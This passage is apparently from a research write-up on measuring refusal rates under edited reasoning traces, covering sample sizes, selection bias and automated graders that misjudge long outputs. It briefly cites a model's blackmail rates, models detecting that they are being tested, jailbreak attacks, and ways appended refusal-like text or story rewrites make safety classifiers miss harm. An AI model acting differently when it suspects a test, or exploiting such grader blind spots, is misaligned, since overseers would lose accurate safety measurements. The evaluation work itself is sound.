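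Even those 15 points might not come from recognition, because another author's wording may also be blunter or more confident. Testing several foreign styles would help check this. The experimenter can also ask the model about authorship in separate copies of the rollouts, so that the question doesn't affect the refusals, and include untouched traces to measure false positives. Discarding every rollout in which the model reports an insertion is a poor remedy. If refusing makes the model more likely to disown the earlier text, this filter removes too many refusals and biases the result.

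The comparison also needs on-policy text, meaning sentences that the model produced in context. Rewording had little effect on resistance in the preference test, yet Macar and colleagues found that resampled sentences influenced blackmail far more than foreign ones did. These findings are compatible because the model in the preference test wrote its "own" insertions on instruction. Both versions therefore made an argument that the model would not normally have made, whereas Macar and colleagues' resampled sentences were on-policy.

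### How detection could distort the effect of length

A longer insertion gives the model more text in which to notice an odd phrase, an unfamiliar style or a claim it would reject. As a simple illustration, suppose each inserted sentence independently has probability d of making the model reject the whole passage and return to its usual behaviour. After k sentences, the probability of rejection is:

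D(k) = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

If d is 1 percent, the model rejects about 10 percent of ten-sentence passages and 40 percent of fifty-sentence ones. The measured refusal rate mixes the rollouts in which the model rejects the passage with those in which it follows it:

Measured refusal rate = D(k) × usual refusal rate + (1 − D(k)) × refusal rate after following the passage

Suppose the model usually refuses 90 percent of the time, and the inserted reasoning favours compliance.

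| | Ten sentences | Fifty sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that the model rejects | 10% | 40% |
| Measured refusals, if the model refuses 60% of the time after following either passage | 63% | 72% |
| Measured refusals, if following the longer passage lowers refusals from 60% to 45% | 63% | 63% |

In the middle row, longer reasoning appears to make the model safer by nine points, although length has no effect when the model follows the passage. In the bottom row, longer reasoning makes the model less safe by 15 points, but the model's rejection of the passage hides the whole effect. If the inserted reasoning had favoured refusal and the model usually complied, rejection would lower the refusal rate, and longer reasoning could appear to make the model less safe.

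Forced continuation raises the same concern, because the longest traces also contain the most inserted words. A model might not notice one inserted "Wait" but might notice twenty. It might also infer that someone is testing it, which could change its behaviour in other ways.

Models do not necessarily reject longer edits more often, however. In the study by Napa and colleagues, models tended to notice a single irrelevant sentence more often than they noticed that the whole trace had been replaced or its second half removed. A sentence about the rainforest stands out from the reasoning around it, while a trace written entirely by another model can be consistent throughout. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 percent of the invented past answers, which ran to several sentences, but 35 percent of the shorter direct-answer openings. A long passage can also give the model more reasons to adopt the position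 it argues for.

None of these studies measured how detection changes with the length of the inserted text while keeping the kind of text constant. The edits used by Napa and colleagues differed in type as well as size, and Wang and colleagues used a roughly fixed length for each kind of tampering. A direct test would insert the first one, five, twenty and fifty sentences of the same foreign passages, and measure both detection and resistance at each length. It would also need to test the model's own text at the same lengths to measure the false-positive rate, because a model may also flag its own writing more often as the passage gets longer.

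Until someone makes that measurement, an experimenter studying length can include a sham edit, which inserts neutral foreign text, at every length. If the sham edit changes refusals more at fifty sentences than at ten, part of the apparent length effect comes from the insertion itself. If it doesn't change refusals at either length, the concern is smaller but remains, because a model that accepts neutral foreign text may still reject a foreign argument for doing harm.

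## How many rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose a sham edit lowers refusals by six points when it is fifty sentences long and not at all when it is ten. Before explaining the gap, the experimenter has to ask whether chance could have produced it. Each rollout is a random draw, so the refusal rate on a prompt is a probability p that an experiment can only estimate. The typical error of an estimate from n independent rollouts is its standard error:

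Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A difference between two conditions contains the errors of both, and their squares add:

Standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If the model refuses 80 percent of the time in both conditions, 100 rollouts in each give a standard error of about 5.7 points for the difference in refusal rates. Roughly 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, of the true difference. An edit with no effect would still produce a difference of six points or more, in one direction or the other, in over a quarter of such experiments.

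An experimenter can choose n in advance. By convention, the test should have a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference where none exists and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. The second figure is the test's power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for language-model tests. For a single prompt it reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

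| True refusal rates | Rollouts per condition for 80% power | Power with 100 rollouts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | about 196 | 52% |
| 80% and 85% | about 900 | 15% |
| 80% and 82% | about 6,000 | 7% |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 | 30% |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many rollouts. Macar and colleagues drew 100 rollouts for each sentence. With that many per condition, an experiment would miss a real ten-point change about half the time, so a null result would be weak evidence that the edit had no effect.

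These formulas are unreliable for rare outcomes. If none of 100 rollouts is harmful, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero. But a model that gives harmful answers 3 percent of the time would give none in 100 rollouts about one time in twenty.

### More prompts or more rollouts

An experiment on one prompt can't show what an edit does to other prompts. With K prompts, n rollouts per prompt in each condition, and the same prompts in both, the variance of the average difference (the square of its standard error) is:

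Variance = ω²/K + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(K · n)

Here ω² is the variance of the edit's true effect across prompts. The averages of p(1 − p) over the prompts in the two conditions are σ₁² and σ₂², which measure how much rollouts on the same prompt vary. Extra rollouts per prompt shrink only the term containing σ₁² and σ₂², while extra prompts shrink both terms.

In an invented example, the effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, σ₁² and σ₂² are both 0.12, and the experimenter can run 2,000 rollouts per condition.

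| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |

With only 20 prompts, even an unlimited number of rollouts would leave a standard error of 3.4 points. For a fixed number of rollouts, it is therefore best to spread them over as many prompts as possible. But someone has to write each prompt, check it, and perhaps prepare an edit that fits its trace. If a new prompt costs as much as c pairs of rollouts, one in each condition, the most efficient number of rollouts per prompt is:

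n = √(c · (σ₁² + σ₂²) / ω²)

In the example, with c = 40, that comes to about 21. More rollouts per prompt also make sense when the question concerns only one prompt, or only the prompts tested. The experimenter isn't generalising to other prompts, so the first term of the variance drops out.

Using the same prompts in both conditions greatly reduces the standard error. Suppose the refusal rates in the example have a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts. With 100 prompts in one condition and a different 100 in the other, the standard error would be 4.4 points instead of 1.9, because one set might contain more requests that the model usually refuses.

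Rollouts on the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general. If the overall refusal rate in the 20-prompt design were 70 percent, treating the 2,000 rollouts per condition as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points, less than half the correct figure. Clustered standard errors avoid this mistake by treating results from the same prompt as related. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error. Resampling adds another level of clustering, because all rollouts that continue one partial trace share its beginning. A hundred continuations of a single trace give a precise result for that trace but little information about other traces on the same prompt.

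Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests of correctness and found that variation within questions usually exceeded variation between questions when both models answered the same questions once. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the problems and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang had no data on refusals, so a pilot run would be needed to find out which source of variation is larger there.

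Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose each prompt calls for a one-token answer, and the probabilities of a given answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. This removes the variation within prompts but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average, and the results describe the model only at the new temperature.

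### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much refusals vary. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A grader labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts had answers with different labels.

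A prompt counts as flipped if even one of its 20 labels differs from the others, so the flip rate grows with the number of samples and overstates the chance that a second run would give a different result. A prompt that a model refuses 97 percent of the time would flip in about 46 percent of such experiments. Many flips were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

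Higher temperatures generally made the labels less stable. Over five seeds at each temperature, the average flip rate rose from 7.8 percent at temperature zero to 19.4 percent at temperature one. The flips at temperature zero came partly from the grader, which sometimes gave identical answers different labels.

Larsen also estimated, for Llama 3.1 8B only, how often a single answer would mislabel a prompt. One randomly chosen answer disagreed with the majority of the 20 labels 7.5 percent of the time. In a separate comparison with the majority of five answers at the same temperature, the disagreement rate was 1.3 percent at temperature 0 and 9.7 percent at temperature 1. These rates are probably too low because the chosen answer counted toward the majority.

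For a reliable label, Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Comparing two conditions takes far more samples. A model that refuses a prompt 80 percent of the time in one condition and 90 percent in the other is labeled "refusal" in both, so even correct labels would miss the change. Wrong labels can also cancel out in an average. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that repeated runs at temperature zero changed 1.0 to 4.3 percent of verdicts, but changes in opposite directions nearly balanced.

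The choice of prompts affects how many rollouts an experiment needs. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89 percent were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Borderline prompts produce the most noise, but an edit also has the most room to change their outcomes. Larsen capped answers at 512 tokens, so models that reason for thousands of tokens may be more or less stable than the models Larsen tested.

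### When longer reasoning widens the spread

Longer reasoning may make a model's answers more variable. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Thinking More always Help?* that this added variability can first raise accuracy and then lower it, even if the reasoning doesn't improve.

Their argument treats possible answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance s², and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with variance r². If the centres of the curves are a distance d apart, the average reward is:

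Average reward = 1/√(2π(r² + s²)) × exp(−d² / (2(r² + s²)))

When the answers cluster away from the target, spreading them out brings more of them close to it, but spreading them too far leaves fewer nearby. The reward peaks when r² + s² = d². With r = 1 and d = 3, it rises from 0.030 at s = 1 to 0.081 at s = 2.8, then falls to 0.038 at s = 10. If the answers already centre on the target, spreading them only lowers the reward.

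Ghosal and colleagues repeatedly added "Wait" to the traces of small DeepSeek models working on mathematics. On school-level problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000. The entropy of its final answers rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at about 6,100, which fits the prediction that longer traces make the answers more varied.

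The theory explains the later decline better than the early gain. When accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent, the model's errors fell by more than a quarter. Random scattering would seldom turn a wrong answer into the right one, because there are many wrong numbers to land on, and it would also spoil some correct answers. A simpler explanation is that the first extra tokens let the model check its work.

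The spread may also come from the word "Wait" rather than from length. In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) took traces without such cues, added a closing marker at successive points and measured the entropy of the next token. The entropy fell and then levelled off as the reasoning progressed. But in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that errors on the same science question were less consistent in naturally longer traces, at similar accuracy. Errors were also less consistent with longer reasoning on multiple-choice safety questions, but there they compared different questions, which may have differed in difficulty too.

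Applying the argument to refusals requires some changes. If the only outcomes are refusing and complying, their variance on a prompt is p(1 − p), so it can't change unless the refusal rate does. One would have to assume that each trace leaves the model with some degree of inclination to refuse, and that it refuses whenever this passes a threshold. If the inclination follows a bell curve centred a distance m above the threshold, with standard deviation s, then:

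Refusal rate = Φ(m/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For prompts the model usually answers, m is negative. Doubling s without changing m would lower a 90 percent refusal rate to 74 percent and raise a 10 percent rate to 26 percent. Rates would move toward 50 percent as s grew, and none would rise and then fall. A rate could rise and then fall only if the desired outcome lay in the middle of a scale, as a safe-completion does between full refusal and full help.

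An experimenter can test this by comparing prompts that the model usually refuses with prompts that it usually answers. If longer reasoning only adds spread, refusals should fall in the first group and rise in the second. If it makes the model more cautious, refusals should rise in both. The experimenter needs to sort the prompts using separate rollouts from the ones being compared. Otherwise, prompts that landed in a group by luck will tend to move back toward their true rates in the next sample, which looks like added spread.

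### Picking the largest effect

The same thing happens when an experimenter picks out the most influential sentence in a trace. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, compares 100 rollouts that keep a sentence with 100 that replace it, and marks the sentences where accuracy jumps or drops. Suppose someone used this method to measure refusal rates on a trace of 50 sentences, none of which had any effect. If each estimated effect had a standard error of 5.7 points and the errors were independent, the largest apparent increase would average nearly 13 points.

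Real effects reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its expected size for the best-looking of k candidates. If the real effects and the errors both follow bell curves, and the candidates share no common error, it is:

Exaggeration = (1 − h) · s · cₖ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h is the share of their variance that is real, and cₖ is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.25 for 50 draws. If the sentences' real effects had a standard deviation of 4 points, h would be one third and s would be 6.9. The sentence with the largest measured effect would appear to be 15.6 points above average, but its real advantage would be only 5.2.

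Choosing the trace length with the highest or lowest refusal rate has the same effect, and so does naming the best model on a leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. They also picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored those winners on the other half. The winners' original scores were off by 2.4 points on average, and a correction based on resampling the tasks reduced this error to 0.7 points.

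Requiring statistical significance is another form of selection. If the true refusal rates are 80 and 85 percent, an experiment with 100 rollouts per condition reaches significance only when the measured difference exceeds about 10.5 points. Any significant difference in the right direction is therefore at least twice the true difference.

The most direct remedy is to choose the sentence or length with one set of rollouts and estimate its effect with a fresh set. Screening 50 sentences takes 10,000 rollouts, and a fresh comparison for the chosen sentence adds only 200, or a few hundred more if the remaining effect looks small.

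Experimenters who report several effects also need to correct for the number of tests. At the 5 percent level, 50 independent tests of sentences with no effect have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison the user runs, including those the user might not report. Neither correction reduces the exaggeration in estimates that remain significant, so fresh rollouts are still necessary.

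Some safety tests build selection into the outcome by counting a prompt as a failure if any of several answers is harmful. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one in k is:

P(any harmful) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a comparison of two attacks on a model, which had success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The first attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second had only one answer per prompt. Even a 1 percent chance per answer gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. In their own tests on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for single answers stayed near 20 percent at most settings, but the rate at which at least one of 49 answers succeeded rose with temperature.

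The same scoring could create an apparent effect of reasoning length. In a hypothetical test of ten prompts, a model with short traces always complies with one prompt and never with the other nine, while with long traces it complies with each prompt 10 percent of the time. The average harmful-compliance rate is 10 percent at both lengths, but the share of prompts with any harmful answer in 50 attempts is 10 percent for short traces and over 99 percent for long ones. That difference matters to a developer worried about attackers who keep trying, but it doesn't mean that the average user gets more harmful answers.

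Adding rollouts does not remove grading error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about adding test items when a grader favours particular systems.

### Reading probabilities instead of counting

An experimenter with access to a model's logits, the raw scores that determine its next-token probabilities, can sometimes calculate a sentence's probability directly instead of counting how often it appears in rollouts. This takes a single pass through the model, even for a sentence so rare that it might take thousands of rollouts to see once.

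Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire used this approach to detect when models suspect they are being tested. The method inserts "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary in a trace and measures the probability that the model would have written those words there. A prompt's score is the highest probability at any point in any of its rollouts. For comparison, Aranguri had a language model count the rollouts that mentioned a test.

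With the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, the logit method scored 0.79 at separating test prompts from ordinary ones after one rollout, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting levelled off at 0.75, even with 100 rollouts. Aranguri reports that the logit method did better than counting while using 10 to 100 times fewer rollouts, both for this model and for a Qwen3 model.

The saving applies to ranking prompts by how suspicious they make the model, which is easier than estimating how often it mentions a test. On one set of prompts, only 13 percent of the sentences the grader flagged began with the chosen words. Taking the highest value also biases a study of length, because a 100-sentence trace has ten times as many chances to produce a high value as a 10-sentence one. Averaging over positions, or measuring at one fixed point, would avoid this.

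For refusals, the possible saving depends on when the model decides. Let q be the probability that the model refuses after a particular trace. The variance of a single rollout then has two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

Reading q, the probability of refusal after each trace, removes the first part. The second remains because the experimenter still has to sample traces. In the identity-theft example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, the opening words of the trace determined whether the model refused, so q was close to 0 or 1 and reading it would barely reduce the number of rollouts needed. Miller recommends using next-token probabilities only for tests without a chain of thought.

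A refusal can also begin in many ways, so researchers usually measure the probability of a typical opening. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the token "I" for Llama 3.1 8B. That token opened most of the model's refusals to questions about hazardous knowledge and almost none of its compliant answers. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses "I can't" for a smaller Llama model. The phrase accounted for about 88 percent of refusals, but its probability separated refusals from other responses with a score of only 0.76 on the scale Aranguri used. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) instead asks the model whether it would comply and measures the probabilities of the two possible replies, but warns that nobody has validated this as a measure of actual refusals.

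Longer reasoning could change how a model words its refusals without changing how often it refuses. A model that opens with "I can't" after a short trace might open with an explanation after a long one, and a refusal rate estimated from the probability of "I can't" would then fall even though the model refused just as often. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to sample some complete rollouts at each length and check that the probability of the opening tracks actual refusals equally well at every length.

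## Graders that misjudge long outputs

Sampling complete rollouts can produce thousands of outputs, too many to label by hand, so automated graders do most of the labeling. These graders differ in how they assign labels and in how their errors change with output length.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader searches the output for stock phrases. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to detect and prevent harmful output, counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of eleven phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method takes little compute and always gives the same result, but a helpful answer can also contain one of the phrases, and a longer answer is more likely to. If each sentence of a helpful answer had an independent 1 percent chance of containing one, the grader would label 5 percent of five-sentence answers and 33 percent of forty-sentence answers as refusals.

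Phrase matching also fails on outputs that use none of the usual wording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that phrase matching labelled fewer than 1 percent of responses unsafe and missed most soft refusals, which deflect a request without openly declining it. A language model grading the same responses agreed closely with human labels on unsafe compliance, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

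A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to separate harmful from harmless text. The HarmBench classifier, WildGuard and LLaMA Guard are common choices. They are fast and repeatable, but their published accuracy applies to text like the examples their developers used.

The third option is a general language model with a written rubric. *Jagged Judges* (2026) prints two rubrics, one with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and one with a score from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). A rubric is easy to adapt to a new definition of harm, but its wording affects the labels. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one model graded every response under three equivalent versions of a rubric, and the average kappa between versions was 0.75.

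Some graders receive only the answer, some also receive the user's request, and some receive the reasoning trace as well. Adding the trace makes grading harder for many of them. *ReasoningShield* (2025) found that graders trained on questions and answers struggled with traces.

### Outputs that are hard to grade

Four kinds of output cause particular trouble.

- The answer opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the help anyway. Phrase matching labels it a refusal. A classifier or rubric grader may label it correctly if it gives enough weight to the later text.
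- The answer gives full instructions and ends with "I cannot stress enough how dangerous this is". Phrase matching again finds a refusal, because the warning contains "I cannot". A rubric that rewards caution may also score the answer too leniently.
- The trace works out harmful detail and the answer is a clean refusal. A grader that receives only the answer labels it a refusal, while one that receives both may label it harmful. Either can be right, depending on whether users can read the trace.
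- The software cuts the output before grading it. In one of its tests, *TRACE* let models write up to 2,048 tokens but passed only the first 512 to the HarmBench classifier. An answer that reaches the dangerous detail at token 600 would look harmless. If the software applied the same cut to a trace followed by an answer, the classifier might never receive the answer.

### How grading error changes a comparison

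Two numbers describe a grader's errors on a yes-or-no outcome. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the grader labels harmful, and specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it labels harmless. "Truly" here means according to careful human labellers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the standard formula for the rate such a grader will report:

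Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the harmful outputs that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent in both conditions of an experiment. If the true harmful-compliance rates are 10 and 30 percent, the observed rates are 36 and 48 percent. Both are too high, and the difference has shrunk from 20 points to 12. When the errors are equal in both conditions, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

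Observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. If J is above zero, equal errors can hide a real effect but can't create one or reverse its direction.

Differential grading error, where the error rates differ between conditions, can do both. Suppose the true harmful-compliance rate is 20 percent with both short and long reasoning, and the grader never marks a harmless output as harmful. It misses 12 percent of harmful outputs when they are short and 40 percent when they are long. The observed rates are then 0.88 × 20 = 17.6 percent and 0.60 × 20 = 12 percent, so longer reasoning seems to make the model safer.

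False alarms can cancel or reverse this error. In the lower two rows of the table, the grader misses the same shares of harmful outputs as before but also flags 7 percent of harmless long outputs. Reasoning length has no true effect in any row.

| True rate in both conditions | False alarms on long outputs | Observed, short | Observed, long | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 17.6% | 12.0% | −5.6 points |
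| 20% | 7% | 17.6% | 17.6% | None |
| 2% | 7% | 1.8% | 8.1% | +6.3 points |

The last two rows use the same grader with the same errors. When almost all outputs are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than misses. The same grader could therefore make longer reasoning look harmless on one set of prompts and dangerous on another.

### Error rates and output length

The clearest evidence that added text can mislead a safety grader comes from Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*. They appended benign text to 100 model responses that people had already labelled, half of them as harmful. The original responses stayed in place, so the correct labels didn't change. As the appended text grew, the number of harmful responses that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 6 to 47 out of 50 (12 to 94 percent).

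The effect of added text varied among other classifiers. With one fixed passage appended, the share of harmful responses that WildGuard missed rose from 2 to 100 percent, and LLaMA Guard's miss rate rose from 4 to 8 percent. ShieldGemma's fell from 50 to 28 percent. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a longer output will lead to more misses.

The appended text also resembled a refusal, so its content may have caused the classifiers' errors as much as its length did. Appending neutral text of the same length would have helped separate the two effects. Few real answers contain complete instructions followed by a long refusal, so 94 percent is a poor estimate of how often the classifier misses harm in ordinary long answers.

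A change in style alone can make a grader miss more harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 percent of harmful responses in their original form and 36 percent after Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite them as stories. Human labellers gave the rewritten responses the same labels as the originals. If longer reasoning changes how a model phrases its answers, a grader's error rate could change even if the answers stay the same length.

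Measurements on outputs of natural length are scarce, and none of those below compares answers written after short traces with answers written after long ones. *TRACE* sorted responses by length and tested two detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes. Each raises an alarm once its risk score crosses a threshold, so a long response gives it more chances to do so. The researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of safe validation responses. On one of two test sets, most of both detectors' false alarms fell in the longest fifth of safe responses. If the overall false-alarm rate were exactly 5 percent, the rate in that fifth would be above 12.5 percent. This error would make long outputs look more dangerous, whereas the HarmBench classifier's misses would make them look safer.

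*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared a rubric-based GPT-5 grader with human labels on 1,250 responses, in four categories of harm. The grader matched the human labels on 93 percent of its 5,000 decisions, but it identified only 48 percent of the 146 cases that people had labelled harmful. Its specificity was about 95 percent, which gives a J of 0.43. If the grader had these error rates in both conditions of an experiment, a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 4. On the users' prompts, which were typically about a tenth as long as the responses, the same grader identified 92 percent of the harmful cases.

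Hu and colleagues note that grading errors tended to occur in longer responses. But when language models sorted the 329 errors by main cause, none fell under a harmful passage being overlooked in a long, otherwise safe response. The main cause was educational, fictional or similar framing in 47 percent of the errors and harmless text containing alarming words in 43 percent. Length may therefore predict errors partly because long answers explain more. If so, comparing only answers of equal length would not remove the problem.

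*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent effect of length when models graded quality instead of safety. It tested four strong language models on six datasets. Their accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, which covered research reports, scientific surveys and checks of whether an answer was correct, but showed no steady decline on the other three.

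Some graders tested by Chen and colleagues returned no verdict, either because the text exceeded their input limit or because they refused to assess sensitive material. In a safety experiment, these failures would probably be most common on the longest and most dangerous outputs. Dropping those outputs would bias the comparison, just as dropping unfinished runs does.

### Graders tested on jailbreak attacks

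*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether classifiers stay accurate on outputs from different models and jailbreak attacks, methods of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The study used 100 harmful requests, five ways of submitting them and four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs and judged 1,437 (22 percent) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four widely used classifiers often had accuracy close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

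To save labour, the researchers had people label only outputs that a separate grader had already flagged as harmful, so this test included few obvious refusals. The classifiers would probably do better on a full set of outputs, where many cases are easy. Because people didn't label the unflagged outputs, the study also can't measure how much harm the separate grader missed.

When comparing conditions, variation in the grader's accuracy matters more than its low average. On plain requests with no attack, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45 percent of the time for a Llama model and 58 percent for a larger Gemma model, so a comparison of the two models would be affected by unequal grading error. Editing a trace could also change the classifier's accuracy if, for example, forced continuation produces repetitive or garbled answers unlike the classifier's training examples.

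The researchers also corrected each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the classifier's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful. In their main example, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. That attack samples many responses to each request and counts as successful if the classifier flags any of them, so each extra response adds another chance of a false alarm.

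Correcting for precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful outputs that a grader missed. The earlier example has no false alarms, so precision is 100 percent in both conditions. The correction would therefore leave the observed rates at 17.6 and 12 percent, and the false safety gain would remain.

### Whether longer reasoning lengthens the answer

A grader that receives both the trace and the answer gets more text when the reasoning is longer. If it receives only the answer, as in the experiments by Ri and colleagues and by Yamaguchi and colleagues, length can mislead it only if longer reasoning also changes the length of the answer. There is little evidence on whether it does. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports that responses were consistently longer with a model's thinking mode on, but if its token counts include the trace, they would rise even if the answers stayed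 the same length.

Shorter reasoning can also make answers longer, because a model may move its working into the visible answer. A small Qwen model seems to have done this when Li and colleagues closed its trace immediately. In an experiment with forced stops, the condition with less reasoning could therefore have longer answers, and a grader that misses more harm in long answers would then make short reasoning look safer, the opposite of the example above. A token limit shared by the trace and the answer could also make answers longer when reasoning is shorter, because a short trace leaves more room for the answer.

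Experimenters can check this with little extra work by reporting answer lengths in each condition. An average over all answers isn't enough, because refusals are usually short and detailed help is usually long. If longer reasoning led to more refusals, the average answer would become shorter even if neither kind of answer changed in length. Comparing lengths across conditions separately for harmful and harmless answers avoids this problem, but it requires reliable labels for at least a sample of the outputs.

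### Measuring and correcting the error

The most informative remedy is to have people label a random sample of outputs from each condition, with short and long outputs both well represented. The sample needs to include outputs that the grader labelled harmless, since those are the only ones that can reveal misses. With sensitivity and specificity estimated from the sample, an experimenter can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

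Estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with no false alarms, the correction gives 17.6 / 0.88 = 20 percent for short outputs and 12 / 0.60 = 20 percent for long ones, so the false safety gain disappears. But the correction must use separate error rates for each condition. If the experimenter pooled the labels and used the average sensitivity of 0.74 for both, the corrected rates would be 23.8 and 16.2 percent, and the false gain would grow from 5.6 points to 7.6.

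*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real data. A language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and it was much worse at grading the first model's answers than the second's. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident error, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

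A method called PPI++ copes better with poor graders. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

Estimated true rate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ falls toward zero as the grader gets worse, so the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put the first model ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true gap.

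Both methods need many labels. Suppose people label 250 random outputs per condition in the earlier example, about 50 of them harmful in each condition. Even if the grader had no false positives and graded an unlimited number of outputs, the corrected difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of about 7 points, so adding the grader would reduce it by only about 2 points.

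With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to invented titles in recommendations. For one film catalogue, the paper estimated specificity from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Human labels can also depend on length. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) studied people answering questions with help from a language model. When the model's output was wrong, they answered correctly an estimated 54 percent of the time with medium-length outputs, 25 percent with short ones and 31 percent with long ones. Having two people label each long output independently would help reveal careless reading, but it would double the labelling work. Labellers should not see the grader's verdict, because it can bias their judgement toward it.

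An easier check is to give the grader pairs of texts that differ only in length. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a short refusal and with a refusal padded with empty phrases, then has the same grader score both. The padding is like a sham edit that tests the grader instead of the model. This check can reveal whether padding makes the grader flag harmless refusals, but testing whether padding makes it miss harmful answers would require padding those with neutral text as well.

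If the grader doesn't know the experimental condition, it can't favour outputs because of a label such as "high effort". The experimenter also has to remove formatting and inserted phrases that reveal the condition. The condition is harder to hide when the grader receives the trace, because the trace's length may reveal it. Hiding the condition also doesn't correct grading errors caused by length itself.

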